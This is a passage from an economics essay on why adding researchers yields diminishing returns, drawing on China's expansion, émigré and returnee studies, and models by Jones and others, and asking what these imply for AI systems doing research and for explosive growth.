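China has also gained talent by bringing scientists home. Shihang Ru and colleagues followed more than 1.2 million authors in a set of highly selective journals from 2003 to 2022, according to *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. They counted scientists as returnees if their name appeared to be Chinese and their affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. By this measure, 31 scientists returned in 2004 and 1,409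 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned over the period, more than half from the United States.

Cao, Baas and colleagues (2019), in *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System*, found that scientists who returned to China from abroad publish more than those who stayed, and that their work has more impact. They also point out that talented people are more likely to go abroad, so returnees should do better even if they learned nothing there.

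Ru and colleagues therefore studied the returnees' new colleagues. They chose local scientists who already had foreign co-authors, to separate the benefit of working with a returnee from that of any foreign contact. In the year of the first joint paper with a returnee, a local scientist's score on a citation-based measure rose by about 8%. Three years later it was about 15% higher.

A scientist whose career is already taking off is more likely to attract a returnee as a partner, which could explain some of this gain. The study also found that one additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17% higher score among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author. This adds to the concern, because it would be surprising if being near a returnee helped as much as collaborating with one. The percentage may look large partly because these scientists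 started from a lower level, but returnees probably also choose institutions that are improving and have money to spend.

The gains were also concentrated in chemistry and physics, and were weak or absent in the life sciences. Returning chemists did better than similar scientists who stayed in the United States, while returning life scientists did worse.

Part of what returnees teach may also help their colleagues publish without helping them discover more. Ru and colleagues suggest that returnees bring specialised expertise, international contacts and familiarity with how elite journals work. Expertise can lead to new results, but knowing what an editor wants mostly helps a scientist win journal space that another scientist would have filled.

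### Why the results differ

Established researchers gained nothing measurable in either the study of mathematicians or the study of chemists. The studies differ on total output partly because they count different people. Moser and colleagues included everyone who began inventing after 1933, and these newcomers supplied all of the growth. Borjas and Doran included no newcomers except the émigrés in their total. The two results would be much closer if the émigrés' arrival had made the next generation more productive, but Borjas and Doran's evidence on students suggests it made them less productive.

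Both groups brought a lot of new knowledge, so that doesn't explain the difference. Soviet mathematicians knew methods that Americans had never learned, and German chemists came from what had been the world's leading chemical research system. American mathematics lacked posts for the people who could have used the new methods. A chemical company that saw a profitable new field could hire more chemists, while a mathematics department with a fixed budget often had to choose between a Russian and an American.

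The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Leading journals limit how many papers they publish, so counting those papers can understate growth in knowledge. Patents have no such limit, so their number can grow faster than knowledge, as it did in China.

| Change | Outcome | Room to grow | Effect of an added researcher on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematicians | Papers | Little | Probably less than the person's own output, perhaps two thirds of it, with a very wide margin of error |
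| Émigré chemists | Patents | A lot | More than the person's own output, by an uncertain amount |
| China's 2006 plan | Articles in 40 journals | Little | Unknown, because the study measures how countries share the space |
| Returning scientists | Citation scores | Some | A likely gain for China, but unknown for the world |
| University expansion | Company productivity | A lot | A gain for China, partly from catching up |
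| Missed Olympiad talent | Papers and citations | Assumed | Large for each person, if posts exist |

Three of these changes moved researchers between countries without adding any to the world. When a chemist leaves Stanford for Beijing, American colleagues lose the benefit of having that person nearby and Chinese colleagues gain it. The world benefits only if the chemist does better work in China or helps colleagues there more. The dismissals in Germany are an extreme case. Borjas and Doran cite research by Waldinger, one of the economists who studied the émigré chemists, which found that the dismissals hurt the doctoral students the scientists left behind but not the scientists' colleagues. A full account of the émigrés' effect would subtract the students' loss from the American gain.

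China's expansion resembles the chemists' case more than the mathematicians' in one respect. China built laboratories and universities for its new researchers instead of squeezing them into existing posts, and most of them work in companies, which can grow. The mathematicians' experience is therefore a poor guide to the expansion as a whole, though it is useful for understanding what happens in a few leading journals when a large country starts submitting its best work.

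The chemists are a misleading precedent in another respect. The United States gained 26 professors whom the world's strongest chemistry departments had already selected, and they joined an industry that had not yet absorbed their knowledge. China, by contrast, has added more than two million researchers since 1991, most of whom are neither professors nor among the best in their fields. Many work on problems that thousands of others already study.

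## Why an added researcher may contribute less than the average one

A researcher who joins a growing workforce may contribute less than the average one for several reasons. The ablest people may already do research, several teams may make the same discovery, readers may overlook new work in crowded fields, and laboratories and supervisors may be in short supply. Output per researcher also falls if the remaining problems are harder, even when the newcomers are as good as anyone before them. (Mislabelled research spending is a separate problem, because it adds researchers only on paper.)

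Some of these causes will last longer than others. A country can end a shortage of laboratories by building more, but it can't make research problems easier by organising its research differently.

### Weaker newcomers

If the most talented people are the first to choose research, a country that wants more researchers must recruit less talented ones. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

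No test has measured research ability over such a long period, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. If universities that once took only the most able tenth of young people start to take a third, graduates will differ more in ability and therefore in earnings. The share of American workers with a degree rose from 10.5% to 37% over the period, and pay did become more unequal among both researchers and other graduates.

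Ekerdt and Wu also looked at people who changed jobs between 2010 and 2015. Researchers who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than the average one. But nearly all of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability comes from the expansion of universities. The share of graduates who were researchers fell from 5.6% to 3.7%, which slightly raised that average.

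These figures imply that each researcher added after 1960 contributed roughly two fifths as much as a typical researcher of 1960. (Ekerdt and Wu describe the growth in the number of researchers both as sixfold and as 2.6% a year, which comes to only 4.4-fold, but the result is about the same either way.)

The method attributes the whole rise in pay inequality among graduates to ability, but new technology could also have widened pay gaps by making some degrees more valuable than others. In a newer version of the work, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate that ability fell by 52.6% from 1960 to 2021. Their sensitivity tests imply a fall of about 45% if a tenth of the rise in inequality had another cause.

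Some evidence that does not depend on pay supports the direction of the result. Ekerdt and Wu compared the military aptitude test scores of two groups of young Americans, surveyed from 1979 and from 1997. Those who became scientists or engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later group, while the scores of other workers did not change in this way. In Denmark, the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after the country expanded doctoral places in 2002, according to research by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato that Ekerdt and Wu cite.

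Patents show a similar pattern. Inventors who began patenting in the 2010s received over 40% fewer citations for their early work than those who began in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. This evidence is weaker, because newer inventors may be just as able but need longer to master what others already know.

A fall in researchers' ability lowers the estimate of β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose researchers do not duplicate each other's work, their number grows by 2.6% a year and productivity grows by 1.5%. If ability never changed, β is 2.6 divided by 1.5, or about 1.7. If ability fell by 1.2% a year, for a total fall of 49%, effective research grew by only 1.4% a year and β is about 0.9. With population growing by 1% a year, long-run income growth in the model would then be 1.1% a year instead of 0.6%. With the sixfold figure, β falls from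 2.1 to 1.3, which is a proportionally smaller correction.

Long-run growth is higher because researchers' ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising. A population that doubles has twice as many gifted people, so it can double its number of researchers without lowering the standard. This distinguishes the effect of weaker newcomers from that of duplicated work, which depends on the number of researchers, not their share of the population.

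Bloom and colleagues' adjustment for pay does not correct for a fall in researchers' average ability, because the average pay of graduates already reflects any such fall. The result is therefore still close to a headcount. But even if ability halved over their whole period, American research effort would still have risen about 12-fold, instead of 23-fold, while growth stayed flat.

### Able people who had been shut out

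Many talented people in China and India could not become researchers even if they wanted to, contrary to what the argument about ability assumes. When a country opens universities and laboratories to people who never had access to them, it can add researchers who are better than many of those already working elsewhere.

The share of a country's population who are researchers suggests how much talent may be left to recruit. Relative to its population, China has fewer than half as many researchers as the United States, and India has far fewer still. Suppose that ability follows the same bell curve everywhere and that each country recruits its most able people. The next Chinese recruit would then be about as able as the average American researcher, and the next Indian recruit would be more able. Average ability within China would still fall as its workforce grew, but the world would not be running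 out of able recruits.

Neither country selects that well. A gifted child who leaves school at twelve cannot do research as an adult, and opening more university places helps only those who reach the entrance exam. Olympiad medallists from poor countries published less because of where they came from, which is evidence that talent is lost, but we cannot tell from this how many of China's two million additional researchers are talented people who would otherwise have been lost to research.

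American data on immigrants offer a partial test, since many immigrant researchers come from countries with fewer research posts. Ekerdt and Wu's employment shares imply that the foreign-born share of American researchers rose from about 13% in 1970 to 31% in 2021. Their main estimate is that researchers' average ability fell by 37.6% over those years. The fall is 31.7% if they instead assume that every difference in pay and employment between immigrants and other workers reflects ability. They consider this assumption extreme because it implies that the average immigrant is 85% more able at research than the average person born in the United States. Immigration therefore offset at most about a sixth of the estimated fall.

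If expansion mainly brings in talent that had been shut out, outstanding results should increase along with the number of researchers. If it mainly lowers the standard, only ordinary results should increase. China's output of highly cited papers grew faster than its workforce, which favours the first explanation, although citations between Chinese scientists make the growth look larger than it was.

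### Several teams, one discovery

An added researcher who is as able as the others also contributes less than the average if researchers end up doing the same work. Suppose there are ten promising projects, each leading to one discovery. Every team picks a project at random without knowing the others' choices, and a second team on the same project finds nothing new.

| Teams | Expected number of different discoveries | Gain from the last doubling | λ implied by that gain |
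|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | – | – |
| 10 | 6.5 | 59% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 40 | 9.9 | 12% | 0.17 |

With ten teams at work, the average team accounts for 0.65 discoveries, but an eleventh would add only 0.35. Likewise, in Jones's equation, an added researcher at any given moment contributes λ times as much as the average one, or half as much if λ is 0.5.

In the example, λ falls as teams crowd onto the same ten projects. If the number of projects doubles along with the number of teams, discoveries nearly double, from 6.5 to 12.8. The amount of duplication therefore depends on whether a larger workforce opens new lines of research. Coordination also reduces duplication, because ten teams that agreed to take different projects would make all ten discoveries.

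Published estimates of λ average only about 0.2, with some sign of publication bias. If λ is 0.2, doubling research effort speeds up discovery by 15%, and an added researcher contributes a fifth as much as the average one.

This may be too low, because the estimates are higher when economists measure research by labour or use instrumental variables, a technique that can correct for errors in the data. Random errors in the count of researchers usually push an estimate towards zero by hiding part of the connection between researchers and output. But the estimates are lower when the sample includes only rich countries, which do most frontier research.

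An estimated λ also reflects factors other than duplication. It measures how much output rises with research effort, so weaker newcomers or a shortage of equipment can lower it even if no two teams work on the same problem. The estimate from the Soviet mathematicians' papers was about two thirds, with a very wide margin of error, and the main limit in that case was the number of jobs.

Overlap in what researchers produce would be more direct evidence of duplication, such as patent applications for the same invention or the many Chinese drug candidates aimed at the same few targets. Overlap should also be greater among researchers who cannot see each other's work, such as those at competing companies, than among scientists who post their results online.

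### Papers that nobody notices

A discovery that nobody reads about does little for other researchers, even if it is original. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that discoveries go unread more often as fields grow. They studied 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations among them.

An added researcher may contribute less than the average one for two reasons. Readers who face too many papers may judge new work by how it relates to famous papers they already know, which pushes authors to stay close to those papers. New ideas may also compete with each other for attention, so that none spreads far enough for the whole field to take it up.

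Electrical engineering shows how citations shift towards established work:

| Papers published per year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations going to the top 1% | Citations going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The ranking of the most cited papers also changes less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most cited papers in each subject every year and compared each ranking with the next year's. The correlation was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, on average, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

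New papers in a large field can still become famous, but they seldom do so by gaining readers gradually. Papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in a small field and less than a year in the largest.

Chu and Evans also used a disruption score like the one Park and colleagues used. The share of papers in the most disruptive 5% was 8.8% in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 3.6% in fields with 10,000 and 0.6% in fields with 100,000. Multiplying these shares by the size of the field gives about 88, 360 and 600 highly disruptive papers a year. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 papers added only about 240 highly disruptive ones, so an additional paper was about a thirteenth as likely to be highly disruptive as one of the first 10,000.

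Missing references could produce some of that decline, because they make older papers look more disruptive than they were, and fields were smaller when those papers were written. The figures on how citations are distributed do not have this fault, so they are the better evidence.

Citations may also concentrate on a few papers for a harmless reason. The most cited paper in molecular biology has held first place every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans accept that nobody would call the field stagnant. The paper describes a way to measure protein, and scientists cite such papers because they use the methods, not because they have too little attention for other papers.

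The age of a field could matter more than its size. Chu and Evans acknowledge that a young field may try many approaches and settle on a good canon, which then causes the field to grow. They find that size has an effect beyond the passage of time, but they cannot rule out other causes. In favour of crowding, they find that experienced scientists also cite famous papers more when their field is larger, and that the field's current size affects their habits more than its size when they entered it.

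If crowded attention is the problem, the same number of researchers should achieve more when spread over many small fields, and good ideas should turn up in old papers that nobody cited at the time. Neither would follow if newcomers were simply less able. Crowded attention is a poor explanation for why added researchers would contribute less at companies, which employ most of the researchers China added, because a company that finds a cheaper process can use it whether or not anyone cites it.

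### Missing laboratories and supervisors

Researchers need equipment, money, experienced supervisors and, in medicine, patients who agree to join trials. If a country doubles its researchers and nothing else, newcomers may have to wait for a microscope or compete for the same patients.

In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) used American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to estimate how easily researchers can replace equipment. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is zero if two inputs are useless without each other and infinite if either can fully replace the other. They estimated it at between 0.7 and 0.8, which means that researchers are a poor substitute for equipment.

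For example, if the value is 0.75 and researchers and equipment matter equally at the start, doubling the number of researchers with the same equipment raises output by 39%. The next doubling adds 33% and the one after that 28%. Without more equipment, output can never exceed eight times its original level, however many researchers join. Doubling both researchers and equipment doubles output.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that ideas are not getting harder to find, and that researchers lack the equipment to find them. Few people would deny that modern research needs expensive instruments, but it is less clear that equipment was scarce. American research capital grew by 3.4% a year and research labour by 2.1%. Growiec and colleagues estimate that research labour also became about 1% more productive each year, but even with that gain included, labour grew slightly more slowly than capital.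 Their conclusion therefore depends on how productive the capital was, which they had to infer from the same patent data.

Other evidence suggests that equipment matters but does not show a shortage of it. By one estimate, growth in inputs other than labour explains at least 77% of the growth in American ideas since the early 1960s. In universities, the number of papers since 2003 has followed research spending more closely than it has followed the number of researchers.

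A shortage of money is a weak explanation for why an added researcher in China might contribute less than the average one, because research spending there grew much faster than the number of researchers. Companies and universities can buy instruments within a few years, though some of the most advanced ones are hard to get.

Experienced supervisors are harder to add quickly. China's research workforce has recently grown by 6.6% a year. If a workforce grows at that rate for 15 years and nobody retires, it ends up with 1.6 people with less than 15 years' experience for every one with more. At 3% a year, the ratio is 0.6. The gains that Chinese scientists made after working with returnees may partly reflect a shortage of experienced supervisors.

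The supply of eligible patients limits some research more than funding does. A chemist can design another cancer drug, but doctors still have to test it on people with the right disease, and a patient can usually join only one trial at a time. Adding chemists would therefore increase the number of candidate drugs more than the number of approved ones.

When an input is in short supply, existing researchers produce much more once they get more of it. If a second microscope raises a laboratory's output more than hiring another scientist at the same cost, equipment is the constraint. Scarce inputs should also become more expensive or harder to get, for example through higher pay for senior scientists or longer waits for instruments. A shortage of supervisors should ease by itself as newcomers gain experience, so output per researcher should recover some years after a rapid expansion slows.

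### Harder problems

Researchers who are as able as ever, well equipped and working on different problems may still make less progress because the easier discoveries have already been made. This effect, which β measures, applies to established scientists as much as to newcomers.

If β is above zero, progress slows even when the number of researchers stays the same. Such a slowdown would be the clearest sign that β is above zero, because duplication and crowding should not get worse, and average ability should not fall, if nobody joins.

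Hardly any large economy has held its research workforce constant in recent decades. Japan comes closest. Its research workforce grew by only about 5% between 2005 and 2022, and its output of both papers and patented inventions shrank. But Japan also faced much stronger competition from Chinese scientists and companies, and changes in how often companies apply for patents could explain part of the drop in patented inventions. Japan's productivity is not a good test either, because it depends on discoveries made around the world.

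US patent data seem to contradict the idea that problems are getting harder. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* tracks the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the number of additional patents that came with more research held steady or increased. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady.

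The result is good evidence against a collapse in what an added researcher produces, provided patents did not become more trivial. It is weaker evidence against a positive β, because β concerns percentage improvements. Suppose 1,000 scientists develop one new cancer drug every decade, and each drug adds a month to patients' lives. The first raises survival from 10 months to 11, a gain of 10%. A later one raises it from 20 months to 21, a gain of 5%. The number of drugs per scientist has not changed, but the growth rate of survival per scientist has halved.

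Data from Growiec and colleagues show the same contrast. Patent applications per research worker rose by 1.1% a year between 1968 and 2019, but applications as a percentage of the patents already in force, again per research worker, fell by 1.3% a year. Whether research became more or less productive therefore depends on whether one counts ideas or measures growth.

### Why the expansion cannot separate λ from β

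When research effort grows steadily, the pace of progress depends only on the ratio of λ to β. Heavy duplication (low λ) with problems that get harder slowly (low β) therefore fits the same history as no duplication (high λ) with problems that get harder quickly (high β). The actual expansion of the research workforce was close enough to steady that these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

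The world's research workforce grew by about 3.2% a year before 2003 and 3.5% a year afterwards. The table applies these rates to three pairs of values, assuming that technological growth had settled at its long-run rate by 2003. The last two columns show what would have happened if the number of researchers had instead doubled at once and then kept growing by 3.2% a year.

| λ | β | Technology growth before 2003 | Technology growth in 2022 | Growth just after an overnight doubling | Technology above its old path 25 years after the doubling |
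|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.07% | 1.11% | 2.1% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.07% | 1.09% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.07% | 1.08% | 1.2% | 4% |

The predictions for 2022 differ by at most 0.03 or 0.04 percentage points a year. American productivity growth varies from one period to the next by about ten times as much, so no one could use it to tell which pair is right. Better statistics would help little, because the expansion was too gradual to make the predictions in the three cases differ much.

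An overnight doubling would easily distinguish the three pairs. All three lead to the same gain eventually, but the gain after 25 years is four times as large with the first pair as with the last, so the choice between them matters a great deal for results within a working lifetime.

Possible changes in researchers' ability make the problem worse, because they offer another way to fit the same record. The American history that gives a β of 1.7 if ability is constant also fits a β of 0.9 if ability falls by 1.2% a year. Unlike the pairs in the table, these two accounts imply different distant futures, because ability stops falling when the share of people in research stops rising. Earnings and test scores can help to choose between them, but the number of researchers and the growth of productivity cannot.

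## What the expansion implies for adding AI researchers

Many doubts that AI will speed up growth rest on the argument that the world has added millions of researchers since 1990 without a jump in growth, so adding AI systems that do research will not cause one either. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from an American think tank, makes a version of this argument for the United States, where the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 yet productivity growth was weak.

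The argument is strong against Romer's 1990 model. It is weak against Jones's because the growth rate of the world's research workforce hardly changed. AI could make research effort double every year, and nobody has observed the effects of growth that fast.

The lesson of this precedent also depends on why growth stayed flat. If ideas became harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues hold, the remedy is more researchers, and AI could supply them. EIG leans towards the explanation in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which is that companies get as many ideas from their research as ever but something common to all of them holds back their growth. The essay's possible causes include slower spread of ideas from leading companies to the rest, slower growth in the number of workers, and large companies that use political connections to keep out rivals. Having many more new ideas would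 not remove any of these causes.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

Cowen expects AI to raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point, though in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) he calls this "very much a guess". He gave Patel the figure in their interview and repeated it in another in January 2026.

His main reason is that other things will hold AI back. He estimates that government, health care, education and nonprofits make up about half of the American economy, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly. As the rest of the economy becomes more efficient, these sectors take up a growing share of it, which economists call cost disease. He also thinks that when one input becomes abundant, the others matter more. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would depend on how fast regulators approved them. He told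 Patel that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce. He expects energy shortages too, and growing opposition from people who do not want their world to change.

Cowen's half point of extra growth a year would make people about 22% richer after 40 years. In Jones's model, with λ at 1 and β at 3, a sudden 2.2-fold increase in research effort has the same effect over that period. Cowen's figure is therefore about right, even by Jones's equation, if AI amounts to a little more than one doubling of the world's researchers. If AI amounts to a thousandfold increase, bottlenecks would have to cancel nearly all of it for his figure to hold.

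One of Cowen's examples leads to a similar number. He suggests that a drug that might have taken 20 years could take 10. If every innovation arrived ten years sooner, the economy would run ten years ahead of its old path. With growth of 2% a year, that also makes people 22% richer, which adds half a percentage point to annual growth if the gain takes 40 years to arrive. This counts only the shorter wait for each discovery, so the gain would be larger if AI also increased the number of discoveries under way.

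### Replies to Cowen

Patel objected that cost disease comes from a shortage of workers. He argued that barbers become expensive because they could earn more elsewhere, but if AI can do any job, every barbershop can have a thousand times the workers. He also asked whether a company with a thousand times as many people like its best employee would grow no faster. Cowen replied that intelligence has little effect on what people earn, and that very successful people have a rare combination of eight or nine strong traits.

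Earnings are a poor guide to the value of research talent, though. Because anyone can use an idea, most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people who never pay the person who made it. And if success depends on a rare combination of traits, an AI system that had it would be worth copying many times. Cowen's emphasis on the best people gives him more reason than Jones to care whether AI can match them.

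Energy is also a poor reason to expect only half a point of growth. A power shortage would limit AI only after its use had grown enormously, and by then AI would presumably have produced a good deal of growth. Cowen's general point about abundant inputs is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that people will not find many new uses for intelligence once it is cheap.

Patel's strongest historical example was China, which grew by around 10% a year for decades. Cowen answered that it had started from an income of about $200 per person. China's growth shows that a society can absorb very rapid change, though most of that growth was catch-up. *The Simple Mathematics of Chinese Innovation* (2025), published on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, is more hopeful about China's research. It argues that a cure for cancer becomes more likely as more scientists look for one, and that a world with several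 scientific powers will grow faster.

Another reply is that money could never multiply human researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows what changes in models like Jones's if money can multiply researchers. Suppose an economy doubles its workers, machines and researchers. Output doubles because there is twice as much of everything, and with γ at one third the additional ideas eventually raise it by another 26%, to about 2.5 times its original level. An economy whose workers are AI systems can spend that surplus on more workers, so each doubling helps pay for the next and growth accelerates. A human economy cannot simply spend it on more people, because population grows slowly for biological reasons.

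In *The Great Inflection?* (June 2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. Clancy is an economist who reviews research on innovation, and Besiroglu was then associate director of Epoch, which studies trends in AI. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. If AI could do most or all human tasks, the chance of explosive growth would be 65% by Besiroglu's estimate and 10 to 20% by Clancy's.

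Clancy's case starts from a model in which an invention requires completing every one of many different tasks. If machines take over half of the tasks and the people who did them move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many people and research goes twice as fast. Machines must do 90% of the tasks to make research ten times as fast, and 99.9% to make it a thousand times as fast. The model also explains why past automation did not speed up growth. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year while every task needs 1% more work because ideas are getting harder to find, growth stays constant.

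Besiroglu replied that tasks can partly replace one another. For example, a laboratory short of people to run experiments can put more effort into choosing which ones to run. The table shows the maximum research speedup for different elasticities of substitution if AI did unlimited amounts of three quarters of the tasks and people moved to the remaining quarter. The figures apply if all tasks are equally important.

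| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Largest possible increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 (each task is indispensable in a fixed amount) | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 16 times |
| 0.67 | 64 times |

Besiroglu said that output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude even if AI could not do a quarter of the tasks. That requires an elasticity of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, which isn't an extreme assumption.

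Clancy listed many obstacles, including scarce data, slow natural processes, licensing rules and customers who prefer people, and argued that together they would slow AI's spread. He also distrusts economic models used far outside the conditions they were built to explain. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu described any probability between 25% and 75% as a reasonable balance of the evidence.

Jones has since put numbers on a case much like Clancy's. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They find that 87% of American productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if no further tasks had been automated after that year. (To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT to identify which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic".)

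If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their model rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, an increase that matches Cowen's half point. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that people do. They also cite two estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next decade: less than 0.1 percentage points and 0.7 percentage points.

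Jones also calculated what AI would add to GDP by doing existing work, leaving out new discoveries. Replacing all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that such low figures come largely from treating bottlenecks as serious constraints. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's results with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

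### How much larger the AI case is

The number of human researchers took about two decades to double. At the pace of 2005–2022, a tenfold increase would take 60 years and a thousandfold increase 180 years. Discussions of AI are about increases of this size within a few years.

With γ at one third, ten times the research effort eventually makes technology 2.15 times as advanced as it would have been, and a thousand times the effort makes it 10 times as advanced. The path to those levels depends on λ. The table assumes that research effort rises tenfold overnight and then goes back to growing at 3% a year.

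| Years after the jump | Growth per year, λ = 1 and β = 3 | Technology relative to old path, λ = 1 and β = 3 | Growth per year, λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5 | Technology relative to old path, λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 3.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.31 | 2.7% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 | 2.4% | 1.19 |
| 25 | 1.7% | 1.79 | 1.9% | 1.41 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 | 1.5% | 1.66 |
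| Eventually | 1.0% | 2.15 | 1.0% | 2.15 |

If there is no duplication (λ = 1), growth jumps from 1% to 10% a year, then falls by more than half within five years. If λ is one half, growth only triples at first but fades more slowly. Either jump would be easy to see in productivity statistics, whereas any effect that China's expansion could have caused would not be.

If the number of researchers rose a thousandfold and λ were 1, growth would start at 1,000% a year, which is implausible as a forecast. After ten years, technology would be 6.4 times as advanced as on its old path. If λ were one half, growth would start at 32% a year, and technology would be 3 times as advanced after ten years.

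These figures extrapolate far beyond anything economists have observed. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, more than twice as many as in the 23-fold American increase that Bloom and colleagues studied. The effect of a small error in γ also grows with every doubling. The eventual gain from a thousandfold increase is 5.6-fold if γ is a quarter and 1,000-fold if γ is 1. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell defends Jones's equation as reasonable for many purposes but says it could mislead in either direction.

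The most ambitious use of the equation is Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It estimates that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold within a decade to bring a century's worth of technological progress in that time. The answer is very sensitive to λ. Taking a century of progress to be a hundred years of technological growth at 1%, and assuming that research effort grows at a constant rate through the decade:

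- λ = 1, β = 3: research effort must rise about 380-fold
- λ = 0.5, β = 1.5: about 12,000-fold
- λ = 0.2, β = 0.6: more than 500 million-fold

Forethought expects AI research effort to grow at least ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort, even if developers can no longer scale up training and AI does not speed up its own improvement. That growth is far more than enough if λ is at least 0.5, but well short if λ is 0.2, the average of published estimates. The expansion of the human research workforce does not settle the value of λ, on which this forecast most depends.

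Forethought also states that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times as fast as the number of human researchers. This ratio compares annual growth of 2,400% (a 25-fold increase) with 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of around 80, since the number of human researchers doubles in about 18 years and AI research effort doubles in less than three months. The comparison also counts every improvement in AI systems as additional research effort, but leaves out improvements in human researchers' computers and instruments. Even so, the AI figure could be too high by a very large factor and still exceed any recorded growth in the number of human researchers.

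### Whether AI can enlarge its own research workforce

AI researchers, unlike human ones, can increase their own numbers by doing research, because a more efficient model lets the same chips run more copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such efficiency gains to population growth in Jones's theory. Without them, the number of AI researchers is fixed and their progress slows, as it does for a human workforce that stops growing.

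Whether the loop speeds up depends on the same two parameters. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose the number of chips is fixed, so the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. Replacing R with A in the idea production function gives:

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Growth rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. With λ at 1, progress would slow down at the β of 3 for the American economy but accelerate sharply at the β of 0.2 for computer chips. The average for the whole economy is therefore the wrong guide to whether AI could speed up its own development. Forethought estimates a roughly even chance that AI software improves fast enough for acceleration.

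Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how strongly AI progress now speeds up further AI progress. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. In their model, AI can keep accelerating without more people or chips if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has added about 9% to research productivity since companies launched coding agents, which are systems that write software with little supervision.

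By that estimate, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and see signs that the effect of each point is rising. They add that AI could become much better at making AI software more efficient without becoming equally good at other work. In that case, a rapid increase in AI researchers would help medicine or engineering less than their number would lead one to expect.

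### Which causes of shortfall apply to AI

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of human researchers fell as their number grew. This would not happen with copies of an AI model, since the millionth copy is as able as the first. If their estimate is correct, the same increase in researchers would have achieved more than the human record shows had average ability not fallen. But the copies would also share the same weaknesses, so adding more of them would not help if the model cannot tell promising projects from poor ones.

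AI could make duplication much worse or much better. Human teams that choose projects at random overlap only partly, while ten copies of one model might all choose the same project and make one discovery between them. But a company running all ten can assign each a different project. Competing companies have a harder time coordinating. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the same famous theorem on the same day in November 2026.

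Some evidence suggests that AI already narrows the range of research. A study in *Nature* of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so this difference doesn't measure how much AI helps. The study also found that the range of research topics shrinks by 4.6% with the adoption of AI, because its users move to areas with plenty of data. The narrowing is modest and concerns people using AI as a tool, but it is in the direction a low λ would produce.

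AI systems can read far more papers than people can, so good work by an unknown author may be less likely to go unnoticed. But the problem remains wherever a person has to understand a result before using it. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor question the common belief that AI will greatly speed up science, partly because the number of papers has soared without a matching rise in progress. If AI mainly produces more papers for the same readers, it could widen that gap.

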